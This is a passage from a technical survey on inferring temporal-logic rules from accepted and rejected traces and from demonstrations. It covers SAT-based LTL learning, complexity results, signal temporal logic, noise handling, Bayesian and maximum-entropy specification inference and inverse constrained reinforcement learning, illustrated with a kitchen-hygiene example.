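Constraints connect the variables. Each node has exactly one label, each node after the first has one left and one right child (ignored where the operator does not need them), and node 1 is a proposition. Others encode the meaning of the operators. If node i is "not" and its child is node j, then y(i, t) is the opposite of y(j, t). If node i is "next", then y(i, t) equals y(j, t+1), and is false at the last step. The constraint for "until" spells out that operator's definition in the same way. Finally, y(k, 1) must be true for every accepted trace and false for every rejected one. (Neider and Gavran present all this for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, and note that it adapts easily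 to finite ones.)

The learner gives these constraints to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying them all or proves that none exist. The learner starts with k = 1 and adds a node whenever there is no solution, so the first formula it finds is as small as possible.

No one-node formula (k = 1) fits the three kitchen traces, because no event comes first in both accepted traces. Some two-node formulas, such as F r and ¬w, are true on both accepted traces but also on the rejected one, and the rest are false on at least one accepted trace. With three nodes there are 69 variables, and the solver can find the solution below, where each 1 (true) or 0 (false) is the value at successive steps.

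| Node | r w s (accepted) | s r n (accepted) | r s w (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: s | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 2: ¬, child 1 | 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 3: X, child 2 | **1** 0 0 | **1** 1 0 | **0** 1 0 |

The formula is X ¬s, "the second step is not a serving". It fits the data perfectly but has little to do with hygiene, since it accepts r n s and rejects w s n. Adding w s n to the accepted traces rules out every three-node formula. The four-node formula ¬F G w then fits, but it means only that the run does not end with a wash. The hygiene rule has seven nodes even if weak until counts as a single operator, so the learner will reach it only after the traces have ruled out every shorter formula.

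The method works well when the two groups of traces differ in one important respect. Neider and Gavran applied it to a protocol that networked computers use to elect a leader. They generated 20 event orders in which the computers committed to different leaders and 20 in which they agreed. The learner returned ¬recv(2,1) U comm(1), meaning that computer 1 committed to a leader before it received a message from computer 2. This was the actual difference between the two groups and a useful hint for an engineer. However, the experiment took a lot of manual preparation.

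Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, show what happens when the traces are less carefully chosen. In their example, two processes must never be in a critical section of code at the same time. Given a normal run, an existing learner could return the formula "process 0 is at its first instruction". More runs would not rule this formula out, because it is true at the start of every run. Their tool, ATLAS, lets the user restrict the formula as well as supply traces. When the user asks for a formula of the form G φ, with no temporal operators inside φ and as many mentions of the critical sections as possible, ATLAS returns the intended rule that the two processes are never in their critical sections together. This is an improvement, but it relies on the user to specify much of the intended rule. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*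 (2026) also fixes part of the answer in advance. It keeps Neider and Gavran's encoding but always looks for a formula in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees about the system.

### How hard the search is

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, proved that any fast method for deciding whether a separating formula of a given size exists could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. Because 3-SAT is a standard hard problem, a fast general method is unlikely to exist. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₂ or not x₃ or not x₁", and the task is to choose true or false for each of m variables so that every clause is true.

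The construction uses two propositions for each variable, one meaning "true" and the other "false". Each clause becomes an accepted trace in which the clause's options hold at every step. Each variable also gets an accepted trace, in which both of its propositions hold at every step. The only rejected trace is one in which no proposition ever holds. With m variables, the size limit is 2m − 1. If the puzzle has a solution, joining the m chosen propositions with m − 1 "or"s gives a separating formula of exactly that size. The hard part of the proof is the converse, that any separating formula within the limit yields a solution to the puzzle.

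Every trace in this construction repeats a single step forever, so the difficulty comes from choosing which propositions to combine and has nothing to do with time. A follow-up, *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024), showed that the problem remains NP-complete whichever two-part operators (such as "and", "or" and "until") a formula may use, as long as it can use any number of them. If the number is fixed in advance, LTL learning takes only polynomial time. The hygiene rule needs just two, "if … then" and weak until, so rules of about that complexity are much easier to learn than the general result suggests.

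NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and practical tools have become much faster. Neider and Gavran tested their learner on 192 synthetic samples, and it often timed out on those with more than about 2,000 total steps. A second version learns formulas from small subsets of the traces and combines them in a decision tree. In its best configuration, it finished all 192 samples, but its formulas were 1.41 times as large on average.

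Bolt, the tool of Bathie and colleagues, also splits the work. It lists small formulas in order of size and keeps only one from each group that behaves identically on the given traces. The list becomes unmanageable not far beyond size 8, so Bolt then stops adding temporal operators and uses "and" and "or" to combine the formulas it has kept. With a limit of 60 seconds per task, it solved 14,374 of 15,595 benchmark tasks, compared with 11,468 for Scarlet, the previous leader among tools that run on ordinary processors. Tasks with one accepted trace and many rejected near-copies of it are still difficult. Bolt solved 304 of 500 such tasks, and Scarlet solved only 3.

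These benchmarks measure speed and formula size. A tool scores full marks on the three kitchen traces by returning X ¬s.

### Learning thresholds and deadlines

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces yes-or-no propositions with conditions on measured quantities and attaches time intervals to the operators. For example, G[0,20] (x < 10) means x stays below 10 from time 0 to time 20. Learning an STL formula therefore requires both a structure and the numbers in it. Some methods fit the numbers to a structure that a person supplies, while others search for both.

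The numbers create an ambiguity that LTL does not have. Suppose the cook washed for 18, 22 and 25 seconds in the accepted runs, and for 6 and 9 seconds in the rejected runs. Any minimum between 9 and 18 seconds separates them. A common choice is the middle of the gap, 13.5 seconds, which keeps the nearest runs on both sides as far from the boundary as possible. The midpoint is a sensible threshold for classifying new runs, but a health inspector's limit could be anywhere in the gap.

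In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn STL formulas with a neural network whose trained parameters can be read as a formula. A trace is accepted if its satisfaction margin is positive. They add *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that attaches a guarantee to each classification.

1. Set some labelled traces aside for calibration, and choose a tolerated error rate α, such as 5%.
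2. Score how badly each calibration trace fits its true label. The score is lowest if the satisfaction margin is clearly on the correct side of zero, higher if it is close to zero and highest if it is clearly on the wrong side.
3. For a new trace, try both labels, "accepted" and "rejected", and score the fit of each.
4. Keep a label if more than a share α of the calibration traces fit their own labels equally badly or worse. (The new trace itself counts as one of them.)

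The labels that remain include the true one with probability at least 1 − α, provided the new trace comes from the same source as the calibration traces. If both labels remain, the result is inconclusive. Li, Wang and colleagues also use a smoothed version of this procedure during training, so that the network learns formulas that give few inconclusive results.

A network with conformal training was tested on a simulated robot arm, with 2,000 runs for each of two tasks. In the first, the arm had to put a block into a basket without violating a constraint. The learned formula requires the block to be inside a rectangle from step 17 to step 19, and it misclassified 0.5% of test runs, compared with 1.25% for the same network without conformal training. In the second task, the arm had to put block A into the basket and then block B. The error was 2.18%, compared with 5.38% without conformal training,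 but the learned formula requires only that block A stay inside a rectangle from step 24 to step 38 and includes no condition on block B.

Li, Wang and colleagues regard this as a simplification that is sufficient for accurate classification, and they are right for runs like those in the data. It would fail as an instruction, because a robot could satisfy it by placing block A and stopping. The conformal guarantee doesn't help here, because it covers the labels of new runs from the same source, and a robot that tries to satisfy the formula is a different source.

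### Wrong labels and corrupted traces

A learner that must fit every trace will also fit the mislabeled ones. If someone accidentally marks r s w as accepted, the hygiene rule no longer fits the data, and the search moves on to larger formulas that accept r s w.

In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) let the learner misclassify a set share of the traces. They use a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy some constraints and satisfies as many of the others as it can. The rules for the formula's grammar and meaning are compulsory, while agreement with each label is optional. In one test they flipped 5% of the labels in 148 samples generated from 12 formulas, and allowed 10% errors. The tolerant learner was orders of magnitude faster than the exact one and usually found a formula when the exact one ran out of time.

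Tolerating errors also shortens formulas. On data from a simulated pushing robot, Gaglione and colleagues obtained a two-node STL formula with 19.33% errors in 37 seconds, and a three-node formula with 15.67% errors in 38 minutes. But tolerance can cause a learner to miss prohibitions. If only one trace in twenty shows the cook serving with dirty hands, a learner that may ignore 10% of the traces can drop the hygiene rule.

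A correctly labelled trace can contain recording errors, so Fahim and colleagues group each recorded trace with its near-copies. They measure nearness by *Hamming distance*, the number of proposition values that differ between two traces. If no proposition holds during an idle step, a three-step kitchen trace consists of nine yes-or-no values (r, w and s at each step). It has nine neighbours at distance 1, which makes a group of ten, and allowing distance 2 enlarges the group to 46.

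Fahim and colleagues keep Neider and Gavran's variables and add a selection variable z for every trace in every group. If z is 1, the formula must classify that trace correctly. Any formula would meet this requirement if every z were 0, so the objective penalises groups with no selected traces. For each group, the product of the values of 1 − z is 1 if no trace is selected and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises the share of groups for which this product is 1. The user can also name propositions that the formula must contain.

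To test the method, they generated traces from known formulas, corrupted the traces, and compared the formulas the method returned with the originals. None of the ten returned formulas matched the original. In three of the four tests on an air-conditioning system, the method returned the same wrong formula. The table shows that case and five of the six tests on common patterns.

| True formula | Learned formula |
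|---|---|
| G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC) | G(AC → occupied) |
| G(x₁ → G x₀) | G(x₁ → x₀) |
| F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) | ¬x₀ U x₁ |
| F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁) | x₀ U x₁ |
| G ¬x₀ | ¬x₀ |
| F x₀ | x₀ |

Fahim and colleagues call these results preliminary and describe them as partial recoveries that are closer to the truth than an existing learner's. Two of them, ¬x₀ U x₁ and x₀ U x₁, differ from the true formulas only on traces where x₁ never happens. Others are more worrying, because the method returned "not x₀ at the first step" instead of "never x₀" and reversed the air-conditioning rule. A controller that never switched the cooling on would satisfy the reversed rule. The existing learner did worse on "never x₀", returning "always x₀".

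The approach itself may cause part of the trouble. The solver can choose which traces in each group to fit, so corrupted data rule out fewer formulas than clean data do, and the result depends more on the preference for short formulas.

### Rules about numbers and positions

All the LTL miners above need someone to choose the propositions. Kouteili and colleagues, whose program learned the spurious "never move up" rule on FrozenLake, reduce that work. Their traces contain ordinary data, such as the coordinates of the player, the goal and the holes. When they tried giving such data to an LTL miner by turning each binary digit of each number into a proposition, they got formulas that fit the traces but were useless, such as "eventually digit 1 of x is 1".

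The program first works out how the data change. For each variable at each step, it uses a program-synthesis tool to find a function that computes the new value from the old ones. It then merges these functions wherever a single one explains several steps. Given only the pair 1 → 2, the tool might return the strange function x − x + 2, but given both 1 → 2 and 2 → 3, it returns x + 1. In a modified game where moving right changed x to 2x + 1, the program recovered that function too.

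Once it has the functions, the program rewrites each trace as a list of updates ("x becomes x + 1") and comparisons ("the player's position equals the goal's"). It treats these as propositions and passes them to an extended version of Bolt. The extension looks separately for an obligation, F ψ, and an invariant, G φ, because the smallest separating formula was often just "eventually reach the goal", which doesn't mention holes.

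The resulting controllers, learned from 12 successful and 12 failed traces, won all 50 test games on unseen FrozenLake boards. Three methods that imitate successful play won at most 42 of 50, even with 1,000 demonstrations. The comparison is uneven in both directions, since the imitation methods received no failed traces but did receive the list of available actions. Still, the choice of vocabulary evidently matters a great deal, because a rule like "the player is never at a hole" applies to any board, unlike a rule about particular squares or digits.

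### Regularities that nobody intended

A mined rule can be accurate without describing anything that anyone was trying to do. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from internet traffic recorded by 21 receivers on four continents. One candidate rule links two kinds of packet header that appear within four seconds of each other. The rule accounted for between 2.6% and 22% of the relevant packets at each receiver, but 91.59% when the researchers merged the logs. Every receiver's clock started at zero, so the merged log placed packets from different continents close together in time and created false matches. After the researchers separated the recordings in time, the figure fell to 11.64%.

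Kekatos and colleagues also check whether a rule depends on the order of events, by shuffling the events in a trace and scoring the rule again. One rule with a score above 99% did just as well on shuffled traffic, because packets were so frequent that almost any four-second window contained a match.

The shuffle test can expose rules that hold through density alone, but it cannot identify the rule a person had in mind. A kitchen trace with one raw-meat step, one wash and one serving has six possible orders. Four satisfy "after raw meat, no serving until a wash", and four satisfy "after serving, no washing until raw meat". Both rules hold on all four recorded kitchen traces, so a miner has no statistical basis for choosing the one that protects the guests. To choose it, a learner needs some model of what the cook was trying to achieve.

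## Inferring the rule a demonstrator was following

Miners judge a rule by how well it fits the traces. Other methods assume a person produced each trace while trying to follow some rule, and compute how likely that person would have been to act this way under each candidate rule. A rule gains support if it explains behaviour that would otherwise be surprising. To decide what is surprising, the learner needs a model of how people act when they have no rule to follow, and the usual assumption is that they act at random.

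### Counting violations against random behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz grade behaviour by its *violation cost*, the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from a trace to make a formula true, with later steps counting for less. In the trace r s w, deleting either the raw-meat step (r) or the serving step (s) satisfies the hygiene rule. With γ = 0.9, deleting the first counts as 1 and deleting the second as 0.9, so the violation cost is the smaller value, 0.9. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, this measure separates a cook who slips once in a shift from one who never washes.

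The learner adds up the violation costs of the demonstrations and subtracts the average total for a uniformly random agent over the same number of runs. The lower the result, the better the formula explains the behaviour. A formula that is always true scores zero, because neither the demonstrator nor the random agent can violate it. The learner also scores formulas by length, with shorter ones scoring better, and returns every formula that no other formula beats on both measures.

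The rule a learner infers can depend on whether it looks at what happened or at what the demonstrator did. Kasenberg and Scheutz show this in a small world with one good state and one bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and the other action never does. Their demonstrator wanted the state to be good at every step and chose "try" every time, but reached the good state only once in three runs of ten steps. When the score used only the states, "always good" tied with a formula that nothing can satisfy, and the search returned the impossible formula in 18 of 20 attempts. When the score used the demonstrator's actions and their possible outcomes instead, the search returned "always good" in all 20 attempts.

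The second test was less successful. A robot vacuum cleaner with a small battery followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", but the search never returned that rule. It returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean" every time. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these may be better descriptions because they are simpler and lead to the same behaviour. That is reasonable for this room, but a learner that replaces a rule about how to do a task with the task's goal would be no use for learning hygiene rules. The search was also slow, taking about nine hours with the action-based score in a world of 77 states.

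### The likelihood of a demonstration

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turn the comparison with random behaviour into a probability. Let p be the probability that a demonstrator's run satisfies the rule, and let q be the *random satisfaction rate*, the probability that uniformly random actions would satisfy it.

As in maximum-entropy IRL, the learner picks the highest-entropy distribution over traces, here among those with the satisfaction rate p. Since a trace can only keep the rule or break it, the model multiplies the random probability of every trace that keeps the rule by one common factor, and that of every trace that breaks it by another. Under random behaviour, the traces that keep the rule have a total probability of q. To bring this total to p, the first factor must be p/q, and by the same reasoning the second must be (1 − p)/(1 − q). So the probability of a trace ξ is

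$$P(\xi)=P_{\text{rand}}(\xi)\times\begin{cases}p/q & \text{if } \xi \text{ keeps the rule}\\[2pt](1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if } \xi \text{ breaks it}\end{cases}$$

Now take N demonstrations. Nobody knows the true value of p, so the learner uses the share of demonstrations that keep the rule. It multiplies their probabilities together and takes the logarithm. The part that comes from P_rand is the same for every rule, so the learner can ignore it. What remains is the rule's score:

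$$N\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability p and one with probability q. If every demonstration keeps the rule, p is 1 and the score is N ln(1/q), which for a fixed N depends only on how hard the rule is to keep by accident. A rule that is always true has q = 1, so it scores zero.

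A rule and its opposite get the same score, because swapping "keeps" and "breaks" leaves the formula unchanged. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore exclude any rule that the demonstrator keeps less often than would happen by chance.

### A habit that outscores the rule

In the kitchen example, there are 4³ = 64 possible three-step traces, and the four events are equally likely at each step under random behaviour. The hygiene rule holds on 55 of these traces, so q is about 0.86. A different rule, "never serve before a first wash", holds on only 36, so q is about 0.56.

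Suppose a cook gives five demonstrations and happens to wash before serving in all of them, with or without raw meat. The demonstrations satisfy both the hygiene rule, which requires washing before serving only when there is raw meat, and a stricter rule that always requires it. The hygiene rule scores 5 ln(64/55) ≈ 0.76 and the stricter rule scores 5 ln(64/36) ≈ 2.88, which makes the demonstrations about eight times as likely under the stricter rule. The learner therefore chooses the stricter rule, even though washing every time was only the cook's habit.

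A run such as n s n, in which the cook serves without having washed or touched meat, is evidence against the habit. The table shows how much of this evidence the learner needs.

| Demonstrations | Hygiene rule | "Never serve before a first wash" |
|---|---|---|
| 5, all with a wash first | 0.76 | 2.88 |
| 5, one like n s n | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 10, one like n s n | 1.52 | 2.75 |
| 10, two like n s n | 1.52 | 1.25 |

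The model infers the true rule rather than the cook's habit only if the cook departs from the habit in more than about 18% of runs. It allows for mistakes, so it treats rarer exceptions as slips. It needs this tolerance to learn from imperfect demonstrations.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's measure leads to the same choice when all the demonstrations fit both rules. Without discounting, a random three-step run needs an average of 0.58 deletions to satisfy the habit and only 0.14 to satisfy the hygiene rule. The habit's formula is also shorter.

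The score can, however, distinguish two rules that tied under the miner: "after raw meat, no serving until a wash" and "after serving, no washing until raw meat". If all events are equally likely, random behaviour satisfies both rules at the same rate. But washing takes a trip to the sink, so a cook acting at random would probably do it less often than the other actions. If washing has a probability of 0.1 at each step and the other events 0.3 each, random behaviour satisfies the first rule 79% of the time and the second 93% of the time. Five demonstrations that fit both rules then score 1.16 for the first and 0.36 for the second, so the score favours the first.

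The score alone does not prevent the learner from choosing an overly strict rule. If the five demonstrations are all different, the rule "produce exactly one of these five traces" scores 5 ln(64/5) ≈ 12.7, higher than any other rule. The learner avoids this only if its hypothesis class excludes such rules or if it also penalises complicated ones.

### Searching hundreds of candidates

Checking whether a demonstration follows a rule is quick, but computing q is slow because it involves all possible traces. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid some of this computation by using cases where one rule implies another. Random actions cannot follow the stricter rule more often than the weaker one. So if both rules fit exactly the same demonstrations, the stricter one scores at least as well, and the learner can skip computing q for the weaker one.

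They arrange the candidates in a *lattice*, a diagram with arrows from each rule to the weaker rules it is known to imply. The unsatisfiable rule "false" is at the bottom and "true" is at the top. The search starts at the bottom and works upwards, counting how many demonstrations each rule fits. The search skips a rule if it fits no more demonstrations than one of the rules directly below it. Otherwise, it computes q and the score, and keeps the best rule so far.

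The experiment used the grid world with the wet robot, which already had the rule "reach a recharge tile and never touch lava". Five demonstrations were meant to add the rule about drying off before recharging. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules, including oddities such as "be wet before entering lava". The search computed q for 172 of them, took about 95 seconds and returned exactly the intended rule.

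This was one small grid, and the intended rule was among the candidates. Still, the learner managed without the rejected traces that Neider and Gavran's learner needs. The random satisfaction rate does part of the work that failed runs do for a miner. (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast the learned rule with a learned reward that leads the robot into lava when the grid changes.)

### Actions that can go wrong

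The likelihood above treats luck as something the demonstrator can choose. Suppose an agent has a safe action that always reaches the goal and a gamble that reaches it one time in ten. A random agent picks each half the time, so q = 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. For a demonstrator who always succeeds, the formula divides the random agent's probability of each successful trace by 0.55, which gives 0.91 for the safe trace and 0.09 for the winning gamble. The modeled demonstrator therefore gambles about one time in eleven and wins every time.

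*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) corrects this by maximising causal entropy, which excludes the environment's randomness. Its model works backwards from the end of a run.

1. A finished run has the value θ if it keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it. The number θ expresses how consistently the demonstrator pursues the rule.
2. Where the world determines what happens next, the value is the ordinary average over the possible outcomes.
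3. Where the agent chooses, the value is V = ln(Σ e^Q), summed over the values Q of the available actions. This is a smooth version of taking the maximum. The agent picks each action with probability e^(Q − V).

With θ = 3, the safe action has a value of 3 and the gamble has a value of 0.3. The agent chooses the safe action 94% of the time, and when it does gamble, it still succeeds only one time in ten. The learner adjusts θ until the model's satisfaction rate matches the demonstrator's.

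Since the rule may depend on anything that has happened, the model needs a value for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia represent the histories as a diagram, merging those that have the same future and skipping choices that make no difference. They prove that the diagram's size grows only linearly with the length of the run.

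In the test, a robot moved on a grid and slipped to the left with probability 1/32. It had ten steps to reach a recharge tile, and it had to avoid lava and dry off if it got wet. One of the six demonstrations failed because the robot kept slipping and could not dry off in time, but nobody labelled it as a failure. For each rule, the table gives the logarithm of how many times more likely the demonstrations are under that rule than under random actions.

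| Candidate rule | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| avoid lava | −22 |
| recharge | 5 |
| don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava, and recharge | 4 |
| avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| all three | 27 |

The full rule scores 12 higher than the runner-up on a natural-log scale, a factor of about 160,000, though the comparison covers only a handful of candidates. On their own, the two prohibitions score worse than random behaviour, probably because avoiding lava doesn't require a robot to head for a recharge tile. The prohibitions become convincing only once the learner also accounts for the goal.

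The causal model can learn from a single failed demonstration. In another test, the only demonstration was a run in which a robot tried to reach a recharge tile but was blown off course. Under the causal model, that run was more than three times as likely given the correct rule as given any alternative. The older model ranked the correct rule last, below random behaviour, because it uses only the fact that the run failed. The causal model also uses the sensible choices the robot made along the way.

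### Looking for a rule without a list

Both methods score candidates supplied to them. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead searches the space of all finite automata. Its example is a robot that slips into water, detours to a drying tile, and then heads for a recharge tile. The detour would be surprising if the robot's task were only to recharge and avoid lava. The search uses that surprise repeatedly.

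1. Propose a small automaton that agrees with a list of accepted and rejected traces. The list starts empty.
2. Use the causal-entropy model to compute how surprising the demonstrations would be for an agent with that task.
3. Find a trace the agent could plausibly have produced, for which switching the label from accepted to rejected, or the reverse, would make the demonstrations less surprising. Add it to the list with the new label and start again.

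For the wet robot, the third step finds the direct route from the water to the recharge tile and marks it as rejected. The next automaton must then reject that route, and a short rule that does so is that the robot must dry off before recharging. The search favours automata with a low sum of size and surprise, which keeps it from returning a list of the demonstrations.

Given one unfinished demonstration and the lava and recharging rules, the search found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. Given two complete demonstrations and no rules, it learned both the drying rule and the ban on lava. Neither automaton fully matched the true one, partly because some different tasks lead to almost the same behaviour on that grid.

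Researchers have since applied the same model of the demonstrator to reward machines. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses partial observations of a demonstrator's policy, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses recorded states.

### Templates and prior beliefs

Computing a random satisfaction rate requires a model of how the world responds to actions, which is hard to come by for a person laying a table. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, do without one. Their formulas join together clauses of three kinds:

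- **G τ**: a condition holds throughout, such as "the wrists stay clear of the centrepiece".
- **π → F ω**: if the occasion calls for a subtask, it eventually gets done.
- **π → (¬ω₂ U ω₁)**: if the occasion calls for the first subtask, the second does not happen before it.

The occasion π is fixed before the run starts, so the templates cannot express the hygiene rule, in which handling raw meat partway through creates a new duty to wash. The closest rule they can express is "if raw meat is on the menu, do not serve before the first wash", which accepts r w r s.

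*Bayesian inference* starts with a prior probability for each formula and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that formula. The prior gives each possible clause of the first two kinds an 80% chance of being in the formula. For the order of subtasks, Shah and colleagues tried three priors. The first assumes one fixed sequence. The second allows several separate chains, with no required order between chains. The third arranges the subtasks in trees, where each subtask must come before everything that branches from it.

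The likelihood is a rough substitute for the one based on random behaviour. A formula with k clauses gives a weight of 2^k to each demonstration that satisfies it, so adding a clause doubles the weight of every demonstration that still fits. This in effect assumes that random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time, whatever the clause is about. For the hygiene rule in three-step runs, the actual rate was 0.86. Shah and colleagues set the weight of a demonstration that breaks the formula so that it cancels out four that satisfy it. They also tried a likelihood that gave no credit for extra clauses, but it favoured simple formulas that revealed little about the task.

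There are too many formulas to score them all, so the program draws 10,000 samples by a random walk that visits probable formulas more often. It returns a distribution over formulas instead of a single formula. In a simulated navigation task, the program took an average of 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) collected 71 demonstrations from six participants, who laid a dinner table while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. The true rule was to keep clear of the centrepiece, put out every piece the meal required, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. They report that with the prior based on chains, the true rule was among the five most probable formulas regardless of the number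 of demonstrations. Similarity to the true rule, measured as the number of clauses two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either, exceeded 90%.

The prior based on trees added orderings that nobody had asked for. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula required the fork to go down before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke that order, and each cancels about four that followed it. Together they offset roughly 16 of the other 67, which leaves plenty of support for the extra clause. The participants did usually place the fork first, but the learner treated this habit as a requirement, as in the kitchen. Collecting more demonstrations from the same people would not have helped much.

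Similar clauses appeared in a third test, on 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had marked as successes or failures. The formula for one objective, losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which had nothing to do with losses but often happened in successful missions. The learned formulas still predicted the expert's verdicts better than neural networks did, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.67 to 0.88, against 0.48 to 0.53 for the networks. The networks are a weak benchmark, since they predicted the most common outcome every time.

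Shah and colleagues regard extra orderings as harmless because a robot that follows them still lays the table correctly. This is true when all the pieces are there, but if the robot has learned the demonstrator's habit of placing the fork before the spoon as a rule, it must wait for a missing fork even when the spoon is at hand.

### Automata built from observed orders

A factory robot that follows a fixed sequence has to wait when a part is late, even if it could do another step in the meantime. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) designed the method in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* to preserve the different orders in which people do a task's steps. A *probabilistic automaton* is a finite automaton with a probability on each transition, which here represents how often the demonstrators took it.

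The program first identifies subgoals by grouping similar states that recur across demonstrations, such as "the red block is at this spot". It then rewrites each demonstration as the order in which the demonstrator reached the subgoals. Each state of the automaton stands for a set of completed subgoals, and the program adds a transition only if some demonstration contains it. If people place the red block first in six runs out of nine, that transition has a probability of 2/3.

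Baert and colleagues used nine demonstrations to teach a robot arm to build two stacks of two blocks. Each bottom block has to go down before the block on top of it, so there are six possible orders. The learned automaton contained all six. When the yellow block was missing, the robot switched to another order and came back to the yellow block later.

The automaton can accept an order that no one demonstrated in full. If one person places a, b, c, d and another places b, a, d, c, both pass through the state in which a and b are done, so the automaton also accepts a, b, d, c. Four well-chosen demonstrations would be enough to produce all six orders for the two stacks. This also makes the method fast. A general automaton learner based on SAT solving timed out on tasks with more than three subgoals, and a learner that infers LTL formulas from successful runs alone failed to find the right formula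 even for simple tasks.

However, the shortcut would make the method unsafe in the kitchen. Suppose the demonstrations are r w s and w r. Both reach the state "raw meat handled, hands washed", and in the first, serving follows. The automaton therefore accepts w r s, in which the cook serves with dirty hands. The program also records each subgoal only once per run, so it cannot detect when the cook touches meat again. These assumptions suit assembly, where a finished step usually stays finished, but not rules about contamination.

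### What each method assumes about the demonstrator

| Method | Assumption about the demonstrator | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | violates the rule less than a random agent would | how the world responds to actions |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | keeps the rule at least as often as chance, and has no other preferences among traces | candidate rules and their random satisfaction rates |
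| Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia | the same, but cannot foresee or control luck | candidate rules and how the world responds to actions |
| Shah and colleagues | nearly always keeps the rule, and would satisfy each clause half the time without it | propositions and templates |
| Baert and colleagues | makes no mistakes, shows every acceptable step, and takes preferred steps more often | the features that may define a subgoal |

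A learner can infer more from the same data by making stronger assumptions. For instance, if the demonstrator is close to optimal, any more efficient trace that the demonstrator passed up probably breaks the rule. Chou, Ozay and Berenson have developed this idea.

The assumption that people have no other preferences is the hardest to defend. A cook may wash on arrival because the sink is by the door. Someone with no hygiene rule would often do the same, so comparing the cook with a random agent overstates the evidence that the cook is following one. One remedy is to compare the demonstrations with more realistic behaviour. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) first finds formulas that fit every arrangement a person has made. It then uses arrangements generated without the person's specification to estimate how likely each formula is to hold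 unintentionally.

In the kitchen, the reference set could be recordings of cooks who had not been told about the hygiene rule. Suppose these cooks wash before serving in 95% of runs but follow the hygiene rule in only 80%, because they often handle meat again after washing. With these rates as q, five demonstrations that fit both rules give the habit of washing before serving a score of 0.26 and the hygiene rule a score of 1.12. The true rule now scores higher, even though the cook never breaks the habit in the demonstrations.

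## Inferring constraints when the demonstrator's goal is known

Recordings of cooks who don't know the hygiene rule make a good reference set, but someone has to collect them. If the cook's goal is known, the learner can instead compute how a cook with that goal and no rule would behave. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) uses this approach, taking the reward as known, such as one point per plate, and inferring the constraints the demonstrator obeyed. When a demonstrator repeatedly passes up behaviour that would earn more reward, a constraint probably forbids it.

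### Taking a route out of the sum

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this idea as a likelihood. They start from an MDP without the unknown constraints and from the model of Ziebart and colleagues, in which a trace with total reward R has a probability proportional to e^R. A constraint C is a set of forbidden state-action pairs. Every trace that contains one of them gets probability 0, and the other traces keep their relative probabilities. For a set D of N demonstrations that all respect C,

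$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^{N}}\prod_{\xi\in D}e^{R(\xi)}$$

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over the traces that C still permits. If C forbids any of the demonstrations, the probability is 0.

The rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, so only Z(C) can change. Each trace that C removes reduces Z(C) and makes the demonstrations more probable. Removing high-reward traces has the largest effect because they contribute the largest terms to Z(C).

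Suppose three routes to a destination are worth 3, 2 and 0, and a demonstrator takes the one worth 2 five times in a row.

| Banned route | Z(C) | Chance of the middle route | Log-likelihood of five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | e³ + e² + e⁰ ≈ 28.47 | 0.26 | −6.75 |
| the one worth 0 | e³ + e² ≈ 27.47 | 0.27 | −6.57 |
| the one worth 3 | e² + e⁰ ≈ 8.39 | 0.88 | −0.63 |
| both | e² ≈ 7.39 | 1 | 0 |

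Assuming the best route is banned makes the demonstrations about 450 times as likely, while assuming the worst route is banned makes them only 20% more likely. The demonstrator avoided both routes, but would probably have avoided the worst one even if it were allowed.

The log-likelihood gained by adding a constraint has the same form as the score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, which is N ln(1/q) for a rule that every demonstration keeps. Here, though, q is the probability that an unconstrained reward-seeker would respect the constraint by accident. For the ban on the best route, q is about 0.295, so the gain from five demonstrations is 5 ln(1/0.295) ≈ 6.1.

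### Deciding how much to forbid

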